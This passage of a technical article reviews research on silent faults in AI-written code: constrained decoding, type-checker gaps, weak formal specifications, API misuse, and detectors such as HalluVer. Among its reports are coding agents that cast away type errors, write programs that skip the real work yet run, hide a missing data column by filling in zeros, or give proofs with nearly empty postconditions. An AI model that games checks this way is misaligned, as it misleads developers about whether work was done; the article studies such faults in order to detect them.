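| Model | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Ran out, constrained |
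|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 4.4% |

This happens because the constraint rejects some valid programs. It would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that the TypeScript compiler accepted. For example, it does not support user-defined classes or calls to functions defined later in the file.

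One of the rejected programs counts even and odd palindromes, numbers that are the same when reversed. The model called a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defined it further down, which is legal and common. Under the constraint, the engine blocks the name after `is` because the function has not been defined yet. The model then completes the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks for the special "not a number" value. It later defines a helper called `isN`, which the program never calls. The program compiles but gives wrong answers.

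This case is a reason to doubt that constraints can cure hallucination. The engine turned a correct program into one that contains only real names and fails silently. The same could happen to a program with an invented name. If the engine blocks that name and the model uses the nearest real one that fits, the developer loses the error message that would have exposed the problem. Neither group measured how often that happens.

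Running out of time or tokens explains only part of the drop. Qwen2.5 32B lost 10 percentage points but ran out in just 3.5% of attempts. Biagiola and colleagues also mention crashes of the constraining software, and the rest must include programs like the one with `isNaN`. They also found that the model often assigned a low probability to constrained programs. At the lowest temperature, it did so to a significant degree for about 22% of the problems. The difference from unconstrained programs disappeared where both methods had produced a correct solution.

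The two studies applied the constraint at different moments, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write freely, then regenerated only the programs that the real compiler had rejected, to make up for the TypeScript features their engine lacks. Correct programs were therefore left alone. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint from the first token of every program, so it could spoil programs that would have been fine. At the temperature that Mündler and colleagues used, Qwen2.5 32B went from 79.6% to 81.8% in their experiment and from 81.5% to 74.7% in the later one. An incomplete constraint thus seems to help when it is used only to retry rejected programs, but to do harm when it is applied to every program from the start.

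Whether a constraint allows all valid output matters more than the constraint itself. Biagiola and colleagues repeated their experiment with TOML, a configuration file format simple enough that they could write a constraint allowing every valid document. With it, Gemma 2 2B reproduced the reference document exactly in 48.1% of cases, up from 31.3%. Qwen2.5 32B gained one percentage point, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters, gained nothing because it already made almost no syntax errors. When the researchers changed the constraint to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 62.5% to 1.9%. Banning comments, a much larger part of the format, changed almost nothing. The effect depends on whether the constraint forbids something that the model habitually writes.

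Training a model to stay within the constraint only partly helped. After this training, Qwen2.5 32B scored 77.6% on HumanEval with the constraint, still below its 82.0% without the constraint.

Most programmers could not use this method with the strongest commercial models anyway, because those models' public interfaces do not reveal the full list of token probabilities. Coding agents instead run the compiler on finished code and return its errors to the model. That avoids the problem of incompleteness, but the model has to act on the errors. *Opera* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviews a coding agent's work. In one example, from the code of the email provider Proton, the TypeScript compiler reported two errors in one file. The agent fixed one and then began searching another file, although the compiler still reported the other error. The reviewing model had to direct the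 agent back to it.

### Ways around the type checker

A program in a typed language can still contain invented names that the compiler does not check. Some of these gaps in checking exist because programmers want them.

In TypeScript, `(prices as any).smooth()` compiles whether or not the method exists. `as any` is a *cast*, an instruction to treat a value as though it had another type. Languages differ in how they check casts. Java checks a cast between classes at run time and throws an exception if the object does not fit. TypeScript does not check casts at run time. Rust's numeric casts do not fail either, but they can change the value. For example, casting a 32-bit 300 to an 8-bit number gives 44. A coding agent can also use a cast to quickly remove a type error without correcting the mistake, and a loop that stops when the compiler reports no errors will accept the result.

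When a Java program uses reflection, an invented method name causes an error only when the lookup runs, because the compiler treats the name as ordinary text. The same applies to any code that a program carries as text. Suppose a program sends a database the query `SELECT temperatur FROM readings`, but the column is called `temperature`. The Java compiler accepts the query as a valid string, and the database rejects it when it arrives. Some tools catch such mistakes earlier by checking queries against the database's list of columns. Mündler and colleagues mention earlier work that used known column names to guide a model while it wrote the query.

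Perhaps the most common gap in type checking is data from outside the program. The following TypeScript code reads one measurement from a line of JSON, a text format for data.

```typescript
type Reading = { sensor: string; value: number };

const reading = JSON.parse(line) as Reading;
console.log(reading.value + 1);
```

The compiler accepts this code because `JSON.parse` returns `any` and the cast declares the result to be a `Reading`. If the data contains the value as text, `"20.5"`, the program appends 1 instead of adding it and prints `20.51` rather than `21.5`. If the field in the data is called `val`, then `reading.value` is undefined and the program prints `NaN`, again without raising an error. In that case the name `value` is a fabricated reference, but the type checker cannot detect it because the model that invented the field also wrote the type that declares it. A programmer can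 catch both problems with code that checks incoming data at run time, and many libraries do this.

### Proofs, and specifications that are too weak

Even without these gaps, a type describes very little of what a function should do. The `rstrip` call that shortened `prices.csv` to `price` had the right types throughout. A *formal specification* describes the required result in logic that a machine can check. It uses preconditions to state what the inputs must be like, and postconditions to state how the output must relate to them. For the file label, a postcondition could require that the label followed by `.csv` equals the original file name. A program called a verifier then checks a proof that the code meets the postcondition for every permitted input. No valid proof could exist for the `rstrip` line, because it gives the wrong label for `prices.csv`, even if its author never considered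 that name.

Proving that code meets a specification is the strongest form of the idea behind types, but it moves the difficulty to writing the specification. A proof shows only that the code does what the specification requires, so wrong code can have a valid proof if the specification is too weak.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how easily this happens. The researchers collected 1,006 problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces, and gave each one a specification, a correct solution in Rust and a proof that the verifier Verus accepts. They wrote 91 of these by hand. A coding agent drafted the others, and at least two experts reviewed each of them.

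In one problem, the program must find the first and last positions of a target number in a sorted list, or return -1 and -1 if the number does not occur. The original specification had rules for results of -1 and for results of zero or more, but did not forbid other negative numbers, so `[-9, -8]` satisfied it when the target was in the list. In another problem, the program must work out how many burgers of each of two sizes would use up a given supply of tomatoes and cheese, or return an empty answer if no combination works. The specification limited when a two-number answer was allowed but never required one, so it allowed an empty answer where a solution existed.

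To find such gaps, Xie and colleagues tested the specifications with wrong answers. They produced these from correct solutions in three ways.

- A language model wrote five subtly broken versions of each solution, for example with a loop that stops one step early. The researchers kept a version only if it passed some of the ordinary tests and failed others.
- A mutation tool made small mechanical changes to the code, such as swapping one operator for another.
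- A script altered the correct outputs directly, for instance by adding one to a number or reversing a list.

A typical problem had about 2,600 wrong answers. A tool called Post2Exe then translated postconditions into programs that accept or reject a given answer, and ran each program on all the wrong answers to its problem. If the program accepted any of them, the postcondition was too weak. The tool could translate 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and it found 60 that were too weak. The other 152 used logic that the tool could not convert, so the experts checked them by hand and found 13 more.

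In all, the researchers corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark. The 73 weak postconditions found in this last stage are the most informative, because experts had already reviewed them for this fault and passed them. Testing with wrong answers also has limits, since it can reveal a gap in a specification only if one of the generated answers passes because of that gap. Xie and colleagues do not claim that the specifications are now free of errors.

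Models also write specifications that are too weak. For the problem of finding first and last positions, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search that passed every test and a proof that Verus accepted. But the only postcondition was `result.len() == 2`, which just means the answer contains two numbers. A program that always returned `[0, 0]` would also satisfy it, so the proof was almost no evidence that the search was correct.

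Xie and colleagues tested ten models. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from the descriptions for 97.5% of the problems and an adequate specification for 57.2%. Given the correct code and specification, it proved 13.8%. It did all three for 6.8%. Its proofs improved with feedback, reaching 48.5% on a sample of 200 problems within ten rounds of repair. Newer models may already do better, but the benchmark probably makes verification look easier than it is, because the researchers left out problems that Verus could not handle and those that they and their agent failed to prove in the time allowed.

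Verifiers have an equivalent of `as any`. In Verus, the command `assume` makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and other commands make it accept a function without checking its code. Xie and colleagues banned all of these, which was possible because contest problems need hardly any outside code. Ordinary software calls libraries that nobody has verified, so programmers have to specify what each library function does, and the verifier accepts those specifications without proof. A model can write a false description of a real function into the specification, and the verifier will accept every proof that follows from it.

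## The view that the worst fabrications run without complaint

A false description of a real function can do harm even if nobody tries to prove anything about the program. A line that misuses a real function usually looks just like one that uses it correctly, and most code has no specification to check it against. Willison and Krycho disagree about how much an invented method should worry a developer, but both consider mistakes that trigger no error or warning more dangerous.

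The argument is that repeatedly running and repairing code removes invented names but leaves mistaken assumptions about real functions, because these raise no error. The more thoroughly a team runs its code, the larger the share of the remaining faults that are silent. People also tend to find these faults late, after the wrong results have gone into reports, databases and other programs.

The claim is only that developers should worry more about faults that nothing alerts them to, not that every silent failure is worse than a crash. A wrong label on a chart may harm nobody, while a script that stops halfway through moving customer files can cause days of work.

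### A real method that removes too much

The `rstrip` call in the averaging program is a fault of this kind. Here it is in a function of its own, with type annotations and a test:

```python
def label(filename: str) -> str:
    return filename.rstrip(".csv")

assert label("report.csv") == "report"
```

Whoever writes `name.rstrip(".csv")` to remove a file extension has assumed that `rstrip` removes an exact ending. It actually removes any trailing characters that appear in its argument. With `report.csv`, it removes v, s, c and the full stop, then stops at t, so the result is right by luck. With `docs.csv`, it also removes the s and c at the end of `docs` and returns `do`.

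The function parses, satisfies a type checker, runs to the end and passes its test. Pylint, which checks Python code for common mistakes, has a rule against this confusion, but the rule applies only if the argument repeats a character. Pylint would warn about `rstrip(".xlsx")`, which contains two x's, but not about `rstrip(".csv")`.

The damage depends on what the program does with the label. `doc.csv`, `docs.csv` and `dos.csv` all become `do`, so a program that names its output files this way could save three results under one name and keep only the last. The `removesuffix` method, available since Python 3.9, removes an exact ending.

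### False beliefs about what a function does

Programmers and models can misunderstand what an argument means, as with `rstrip`. They can also be wrong about what a function returns, what it does by default, which unit it expects, or what else it changes. All the lines in this table use real Python functions and run without errors.

| False belief about | Code | Expected | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
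| Return value | `if line.find("error"):` | The condition holds if the line contains "error" | `find` returns a position, or −1 if the word is missing. Python counts −1 as true and 0 as false, so the condition holds for lines without the word and fails for lines that start with it |
| Default | `numpy.std(sample)` | The sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1 | NumPy divides by *n* by default. For 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9 it gives 2.00 instead of 2.14 |
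| Unit | `math.sin(90)` | The sine of 90 degrees, which is 1 | The function expects radians and returns about 0.894 |
| Side effect | `readings.sort()`, to find a median | The original list keeps its order | The call reorders the list itself, so a later line that takes the last reading gets the highest one, not the most recent |

Some of these beliefs are true of a similar function. For example, pandas' `std` does divide by *n* − 1 by default. A model trained on many examples of both libraries could easily attribute the behaviour of one to the other, and the resulting number would look reasonable.

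Better types could catch some of these faults. F# lets programmers attach units to numbers, so its compiler rejects a length used as a time. But `math.sin` takes an ordinary number, whose type doesn't distinguish degrees from radians.

Software engineers call the incorrect use of a library function *API misuse*. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs.) Tools for detecting it existed before language models wrote much code. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. Some compare code with written rules for each function, but such rules are often incomplete and hard to obtain. Others treat the most common usage in a large body of existing code as correct, which works poorly for rarely used functions.

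### Real functions chosen for the wrong purpose

A model can also use a function that works as documented but does not do what the program needs. Zhuo and colleagues call this *intent misuse*. In their example, a method called `farthest` has to find the point farthest from a reference point, so it needs the length of a vector. The model used NumPy's `abs`, which returns the absolute value of each component. For the vector (3, −4), `abs` gives (3, 4), but the length is 5.

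Intent misuse fails silently only when the rest of the program can work with the wrong result. If the next line compares two of these results as though they were single numbers, for example, NumPy raises an error.

To measure how often models make such mistakes, Zhuo and colleagues took code from public repositories and removed either the name of a library method or its arguments. StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GitHub Copilot then filled the gap. The test covered 3,000 library functions in each of Python and Java. Two of the researchers examined a sample of the answers that differed from the original code. The table shows what they found for method names. It leaves out missing and redundant calls, so the last three columns do not add up to 100%.

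| Model and language | Differed from the original | Of those: invented | Of those: wrong purpose | Of those: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, Python | 24.4% | 40.9% | 30.4% | 20.4% |
| Copilot, Python | 36.3% | 33.0% | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, Python | 14.6% | 29.4% | 23.6% | 32.5% |
| StarCoder, Java | 55.7% | 34.6% | 27.0% | 16.9% |
| Copilot, Java | 46.9% | 29.0% | 22.0% | 24.5% |
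| Qwen2.5-Coder, Java | 38.8% | 26.8% | 20.5% | 30.5% |

If the sample was representative, about 3% of all Python answers from Qwen2.5-Coder and about 15% of all Java answers from StarCoder used a real method with the wrong purpose. Intent misuse was much rarer for arguments, at 4.0–7.4% of the answers that differed.

Invented methods outnumbered wrongly chosen ones in every row. This is evidence against the claim that silent faults are always more frequent, at least in code that relies on libraries. But the models were older, filled a single gap, and could not run the code. An agent that ran it would probably have removed many of the invented methods but fewer of the wrongly chosen ones.

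Zhuo and colleagues could not run the code either, because they had neither the packages it needed nor any tests. They judged it by the original programmer's choice and their own reading. They did not count an answer as misuse if it used a different function that would have served equally well, such as another way of writing to a log.

The surrounding code often contains enough information to correct a misuse. The researchers asked other models to find a misuse, classify it, explain how it departed from the intended use and then propose a correction. This way, GPT-4o restored the original Python method in 71 cases, compared with 31 with a simpler prompt. These figures include invented methods, which may be easier to spot than wrongly chosen ones.

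### Invented numbers and formulas

Some fabrications involve no function. To convert a temperature from Celsius to kelvin, a program adds 273.15. If a model writes `celsius + 237.15`, a room at 20 degrees comes out at 257.15 kelvin instead of 293.15. The line contains only a variable, a plus sign and a number, so the variable is the only name Python has to look up. The same is true of an outdated tax rate or a formula that divides by a person's height instead of the height squared.

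An invented constant is as easy to miss as an invented fact in prose. Programmers can reduce this risk by importing constants from a library. SciPy, for example, provides 273.15 under the name `zero_Celsius`. If a model gets that name wrong, the program stops with an error, but a wrong number is used in the calculation without one. Formulas, however, are often not available in a library.

### Output that ignores the input

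A program can also run without errors because it does almost none of the work. The following function is supposed to use an AI model to judge whether a review is positive:

```python
def classify(text):
    print("Loading model...")
    return {"label": "positive", "score": 0.98}
```

It loads no model and never uses `text`. It returns the same answer for every review, in the format the rest of the program expects. Someone who tries it on one favourable review will see a convincing result.

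Li, Petrovic and Park (2026), in *Bolo*, had to deal with programs like this on a large scale. Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, hosts millions of them, but many come without a working program for using them. Li and colleagues had coding agents repair or write these programs. The agents could run their code and make up to 50 tool calls for each model. This setup rewards programs that run, and a program that skips the real work has little that can fail. In their example, the code ignored its input and did little more than print some text. They also warn of programs that load the wrong model.

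To find such programs, Li and colleagues built HalluVer, a checker that examines code without running it. It traces the program's *data flow*, meaning which values the program uses to compute which other values. It relies on a predefined list of the library functions that load models and those that apply them to data.

1. HalluVer breaks the program's text into its parts and builds a graph of how values flow between them.
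2. It checks that the program loads the right model. In the paper's notation, this is *m* ← *f*(*M*), where *M* describes the required model, *f* is a loading function from the list and *m* is the loaded model.
3. It checks that the program applies that model to the input, written *z* ← *q*(*m*, *x′*). Here *x′* is the input after any preparation, *q* is a function from the list that applies a model to data, and *z* is the result.
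4. It checks that *z* flows into the final output *y*, written *z* ⇝ *y*. The program may reformat the result on the way.

If any check fails, HalluVer flags the program for review by a person or another model. The function above fails at the second step. A program that loads the right model but runs it on a built-in example sentence fails at the third, and one that computes a real result but returns a fixed answer fails at the fourth.

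Li and colleagues applied HalluVer to programs that had run without errors. An expert then reviewed every flagged program and an equal number of unflagged ones. The table separates models that Hugging Face's standard interface supports from models in its software library that the interface doesn't support.

| | Inside the standard interface | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran | 481 | 1,316 |
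| Flagged by HalluVer | 91 | 119 |
| Confirmed as faulty | 67 | 71 |
| False alarms | 24 | 48 |
| Faulty programs found in the unflagged sample | 1 of 91 | 0 of 119 |

At least 14% of the first group and 5% of the second therefore ran without doing what they were supposed to do. If success means only that the program ran, the agents succeeded for 97.3% of the models outside the standard interface. Subtracting the 71 confirmed failures reduces this to about 92%.

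The paper reports a precision of about 79% for both groups, but this excludes false alarms on programs that used functions missing from HalluVer's list. Counting all false alarms, precision was 74% for the first group and 60% for the second. The reported recall of 98.5% and 100% is also probably too high, since the expert reviewed only some of the unflagged programs. In the first group, the expert found one faulty program among 91, which suggests about four among all 390 unflagged programs and a recall of about 94%. In the second group, the expert found no faults in a sample of 119, but about 30 of the 1,197 programs that HalluVer passed could still be faulty.

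The method works because these programs all load a model, apply it and return the result. Most software has no such fixed structure, and some correct functions ignore their input on purpose. Data flow also shows only that the input affects the output, not that the output is correct. The `rstrip` function would pass such a check because its result comes from the file name. Li and colleagues plan to add tests that compare each program's output with an expected result.

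Developers have reported similar behaviour in everyday work. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a guest article in IEEE Spectrum by Jamie Twiss, who argues that coding assistants increasingly produce code that runs but is subtly wrong. Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its data table. No change to the code could supply the missing data. The older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks to the program. Twiss complains that newer models more often hide such problems, and sometimes goes back to older ones as a result.

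For example, if the missing column held customers' discounts, a model could make the error disappear by filling the column with zeros. The program would then run and charge everyone the full price. Twiss's test was small and used a single impossible request, so it can't establish that assistants are getting worse in general. But it shows why removing an error message is a poor measure of success, because the message here was correct.

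### How common these faults are

Logic errors were the most common failure in the two most direct counts. In 2024, Tian and colleagues tested 17 models on programming-contest problems and sorted the failures into four categories. Mapping failures are mistakes about data types and structures, naming failures are missing or undefined names, and resource failures exceed limits on memory or computation. Logic failures are mostly programs that give the wrong output, but they also include cases where the model repeats itself until it runs out of space.

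Logic errors had the highest rate in 16 of the 17 models in Tian and colleagues' data, although the researchers describe logic as the biggest problem for all of them. The exception is LLaMA-2 7B, with a rate of 76.4% for naming and 54.9% for logic. For GPT-4, the rates were 58.2% for logic, 20.0% for naming, 19.2% for mapping and 2.2% for resources. Each rate covers only problems chosen because many models had already made that kind of error on them, so a developer would see different rates in ordinary use.

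More recently, *CodeTD* found that logical errors account for about 78% of incorrect programs. It counts a program as having a logical error if a test finds the wrong output, so without that test these programs would have failed silently. The paper concludes that static analysis tools are of little help, and its comparison of methods supports this for Pylint. The comparison measures how often each method rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%, and Pylint scored only 52–64%, depending on the model and benchmark.

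Another of its experiments shows that valid syntax is weak evidence that a program is correct. The researchers hid half of each HumanEval task description from two models. DeepSeek-Coder's share of correct programs fell from 34.8% to 19.5%, and CodeLlama's from 25.9% to 15.0%. But over 90% of the programs from both models were still syntactically valid.

Both counts come largely from self-contained puzzles, which need few library functions and so give models few opportunities to invent one. Ten of the 17 models that Tian and colleagues tested never tried to import a non-existent module in the samples chosen for that fault. Zhuo and colleagues used real library code and found more invented methods than wrongly chosen ones. Which fault is more common therefore depends heavily on what the program has to do.

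The share of logic errors can also rise when models make fewer of them. Suppose a model fails 100 tasks, 40 because of invented names and 60 because of wrong logic. If a newer model fails only 60 of the same tasks, 10 because of invented names and 50 because of wrong logic, the share of logic errors rises from 60% to 83%.

Most of these failures raise no error outside a test, so *CodeTD* tries to predict them from the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. It treats these weights as a network, measures how closely the program's tokens connect to those of the task description, and feeds the measurements to a classifier trained on programs with known test results. The method scored 68–86% on the scale where Pylint scored 52–64%, but it cannot identify the faulty line and requires access to the model's internal data.

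Asking a much larger model, DeepSeek R1, whether the code was correct worked better on the one benchmark where the researchers compared the two methods, with 89.9% against 81.2%. Combining them gave 93.2%.

### Whether a wrong answer is a hallucination

The 78% figure measures hallucination only under the broad definition, which counts every incorrect program. Those who prefer the narrow definition reply that these errors are ordinary bugs. Programmers misread requirements and stopped loops one step early long before language models existed, and they already have tests and code reviews to catch such mistakes. If every wrong program contains a hallucination, the word means no more than "incorrect". Willison distinguishes hallucinations from ordinary bugs, and Zhuo and colleagues likewise use "hallucination" only for methods and parameters that a model makes up.

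Tian and colleagues defend the broad sense by separating the study of code errors, which identifies the rule a program broke, from the study of hallucinations, which looks for the reason the model produced that program. In one example, a model asked to simulate a battle on a grid wrote nearly identical functions until it reached its length limit. Python reported a syntax error because the text broke off, but the real problem was the repetition.

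That example is a good reason to look beyond the error message. However, the counts are based on results, and a wrong output doesn't show whether the model misread the task, chose a poor method or misremembered a function. *CodeTD* openly accepts this limit on the grounds that the outcome is what matters in practice.

The narrow definition also separates faults that may have the same cause. Suppose two models fail to produce `removesuffix` and substitute something plausible. One writes `filename.strip_suffix(".csv")`, which exists in Rust but not in Python. The other writes `filename.rstrip(".csv")`. Only the first program raises an error, and only the first counts as a hallucination in the narrow sense. Yet what `rstrip` does is as much a fact about Python as whether `strip_suffix` exists, so the second program also seems to fit Miranda-Pena and colleagues' definition of hallucination as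 a response unfaithful to the facts.

It would be more useful to call code a hallucination when it contradicts the documentation of something it uses. The `rstrip` line would then be a hallucination, while a loop that stops too early would be an ordinary bug. *Refusing the Impossible* proposes a similar rule, but requires the model's output to attribute the false behaviour to the function. A comment such as "remove the .csv ending" would do that clearly. Without a comment, a reader has to infer what behaviour the output attributes to the function.

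Applying either rule means reading each failed program and comparing it with the documentation. Neither of the two large counts included this comparison, so they don't show what share of logic errors comes from wrong assumptions about real functions.

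## How much type checkers catch in Python

Miranda-Pena and colleagues read failed programs one by one to learn how many invented library features a tool can find in Python code without running it. In their samples, the type checkers Mypy and Pyright together found between 4% and 38% of the faults, depending on the benchmark. The researchers estimate that even an ideal tool of this kind would find only 49–77%.

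### How faults escape a type checker

A type checker has to work out from a program's text what each name will refer to when the program runs, but Python code can leave this undetermined until then.

```python
def report():
    print(total)

report()
total = 5
```

This program stops with a `NameError`, because `report` runs before the last line gives `total` a value. Mypy and Pyright accept the program. They check that the file defines `total` somewhere, but not that it does so before the call.

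A program can even choose its modules while it runs:

```python
backend = importlib.import_module(settings["backend"])
backend.save_chart("rain.png")
```

If a settings file determines which module a Python program loads, a type checker can't tell whether `save_chart` exists in that module. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026), which describes a security tool for Python, gives a program like this as an example of code that static analysis cannot follow.

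Attributes can also come into existence at run time:

```python
class Settings:
    def __init__(self, values):
        for name, value in values.items():
            setattr(self, name, value)

settings = Settings({"width": 800})
print(settings.width)
print(settings.widht)
```

The first `print` works and the second fails, because `widht` is a misspelling. But the class doesn't declare `width` either, so a checker reports both lines. A programmer can silence the false alarm by adding a `__getattr__` method, which makes the checker assume that any attribute may exist, so it accepts both lines.

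The next function has type annotations, but they don't help:

```python
def order_total(line: str) -> float:
    order = json.loads(line)
    return order.sum_prices()
```

`json.loads` converts text into a Python value, which may be a dictionary, a list, a number or something else. Its type stub therefore gives the return type as `Any`, which turns off checking as TypeScript's `any` does. Neither checker reports an error, even though none of the possible values has a `sum_prices` method. Without the annotations, Mypy would not check the function's body under its default settings.

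*Navigating the Python Type Jungle* (2025) points out that Mypy mainly checks types that developers have written down and does little to infer missing ones. It even needs hard-coded exceptions for some widely used parts of Python. If a library has neither stubs nor annotations, a checker may have to treat much of it as `Any`. A stub can also be too vague. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give an example that uses NumPy's `random.choice`, which picks items at random from a one-dimensional list. Their printed line is not valid Python, because an unnamed argument follows a named one, but the intended call is roughly this:

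```python
np.random.choice([(3, 3), (3, 4)], samples, p=prob)
```

NumPy treats the list of pairs as two-dimensional and rejects it. The stub doesn't specify the number of dimensions, so the checkers accept the call.

Sometimes the type of a value depends on the data:

```python
means = table.groupby("city")[wanted].mean()
print(means.columns)
```

If `wanted` is the list `["rain", "wind"]`, pandas returns a table, and the second line prints its column names. If `wanted` is the string `"rain"`, pandas returns a series, which has no `columns`, and the program stops with an `AttributeError`. A better checker could follow the type of `wanted` through the program, but not if the value comes from a file or a user.

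Broad exception handlers cause a different problem, because they hide faults when the program runs:

```python
try:
    prices = prices.smooth(window=3)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If `prices` is a list, the program continues with unsmoothed prices. A type checker could warn about the call only if it can determine that `prices` is a list. If `prices` came from `json.loads`, neither type checking nor running the code would reveal the invented method. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a guideline that exception handlers should catch expected failures and not swallow others.

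### Four detectors on code from six models

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested detection on code from Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B. They took the tasks from three benchmarks that require libraries and include tests. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-analysis problems covering seven libraries. Odex has 945 problems in four human languages, covering 79 libraries, but they left out the problems that need no import. BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems covering 139 libraries.

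The researchers compared four detectors. The first two were the type checkers Mypy, which relies mainly on annotations, and Pyright, which also infers many types from the code. The researchers gave both tools automatically generated type stubs. The third was a grammar, a set of rules built from the libraries' own documentation. For the fourth, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether the code would run.

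The table shows how many "imaginary features" each detector flagged. In the study, this term means programs that failed with an `AttributeError`, `ImportError`, `ModuleNotFoundError` or `TypeError`. Each range gives the lowest and highest results among the six models.

| Detector | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
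| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Mypy and the grammar did best on imports, which only require checking whether a module or name exists. Pyright was better at finding wrong attributes and types. The results for o3-mini depended heavily on which model wrote the code. On DS-1000, o3-mini flagged 78% of the imaginary features from Gemma 2 2B but only 26% of those from GPT-4, while Pyright flagged 39% of Gemma 2 2B's and 84% of GPT-4's.

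According to the paper's abstract, static analysis tools detect 14–85% of library hallucinations and 16–70% of all errors. Both ranges match Pyright's results, though the range for all errors leaves out Pyright's highest score, 82% for GPT-4 on Odex. Mypy's lowest scores were 3% for library hallucinations and 4% for all errors.

Pyright's warnings gave no indication of which of GPT-4's Odex programs would fail. About 43% of all the programs failed when the researchers ran them, and so did 43% of the ones Pyright flagged. Pyright flagged 82% of the programs that failed, but a tool that picked 82% of all the programs at random would have done equally well.

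The paper also reports perfect precision on imaginary features in nearly every case, but this figure seems to cover only programs that contained one, which would make false alarms impossible. Across all programs, Pyright's precision on BigCodeBench was 28–34% for the three commercial models, so about two-thirds of the programs it flagged ran without an error.

The abstract also reports that models use non-existent library features in 8.1–40% of responses, but this range appears to be a share of failed programs. On DS-1000, 23.2% of GPT-4's programs failed, and 8.1% of those failures involved a non-existent feature, so such features affected about 2% of its responses.

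### Warnings for the right reason

A checker can flag a faulty program for a reason unrelated to the fault. To find out how often this happens, Miranda-Pena and colleagues set out to read 200 imaginary features from each benchmark, split equally among Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Granite 3B. For each one, they recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged the program, whether the warning identified the fault, and whether any static method could plausibly have caught it.

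| | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Static checking could catch at best | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

On Odex, only 8 of 200 programs received a warning about the actual fault. Many of the other warnings concerned `datetime`, which is the name of both a module and a class inside it. The checkers seem to have failed to distinguish the two. A warning for the wrong reason still alerts the programmer, but to the wrong problem. If the programmer corrects or dismisses that problem, the real fault remains.

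The last row is a judgement about what a better tool could do, not a measurement. Where two people assessed the same program, they agreed about 90% of the time. The researchers think checkers could improve most by following types through a program, including through small functions passed to operations such as `map` and pandas' `apply`. They consider some faults beyond what a checker could catch. For example, a checker may be able to tell that a variable holds a table, but not that filtering the table will leave it empty.

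The Odex results are less reliable than the others. In the automatic count, Pyright alone flagged an average of 49% of the imaginary features from these four models, but in the manual count, both checkers together flagged 19%. A random sample of 200 should not differ that much, so the reviewers probably counted warnings differently. The DS-1000 percentages fit a sample of about 178 programs, which suggests that some cases are missing.

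### What the ceiling leaves out

Even the call to `random.choice` falls outside the study's four error types, because NumPy raises a `ValueError` for it. Programs that run but return a wrong answer also fall outside them, such as the one that used `rstrip` to remove a file extension. The 77% is therefore an upper bound only for faults that would have stopped the program anyway.

Silent failures were more common than crashes in much of the study's data. On BigCodeBench, 20.4% of GPT-4's programs failed to run, and 33.6% ran but failed the tests. About 7.5% of its programs used features that don't exist. If static checking could catch 48.5% of these, it would find roughly one in fifteen of GPT-4's incorrect programs. Checkers also catch other faults, such as undefined variables, so the total share they catch could be higher.

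Many of the supposed hallucinations were not the model's fault. The researchers traced each case to a cause, and the table groups their categories.

| Cause | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types or the order of execution | 57.1% | 42.4% | 34.2% |
| Wrong use of a library | 14.7% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Dependence on the data | 8.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Unclear request | 1.1% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
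| Faulty or overly narrow test | 18.6% | 8.0% | 18.1% |

Unclear requests and poor tests together caused about 20% of the cases on DS-1000, 45% on Odex and 52% on BigCodeBench. Some BigCodeBench tasks mention a "dataset" without specifying that the test will supply a NumPy array. A model may then write code for a pandas table, which fails even though the model invented nothing. Other tests read a chart's title in only one of several valid ways. No checker can find such faults by examining the model's code, because the missing information is in the test.

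Miranda-Pena and colleagues removed the problems they had found unclear or faulty, between 3% and 7.7% of each benchmark, and repeated the analysis. Detection results hardly changed. But they had read only a sample of the data, so similar problems probably remain in the rest.

The code around DS-1000's problems also makes it hard for models to answer in the expected format, according to *DSCodeBench* (2025), which proposes a replacement for the benchmark. Models often return nothing, or code without the required structure, so some failures on DS-1000 measure how well a model fits its answer into a template.

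### Failures of newer models

Claude 3, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and three open models and still found attribute and type errors among the most common Python failures, along with failed tests. In C++, the main failures were unknown names, wrong types and calls whose arguments did not match the function, which a C++ compiler reports before the program runs.

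*Style, Not Self* (2026) provides figures for five newer models, including GPT-5, on three benchmarks that include DS-1000. Of 2,855 programs, 797 failed.

| First error | Failed programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 534 | 67.0% |
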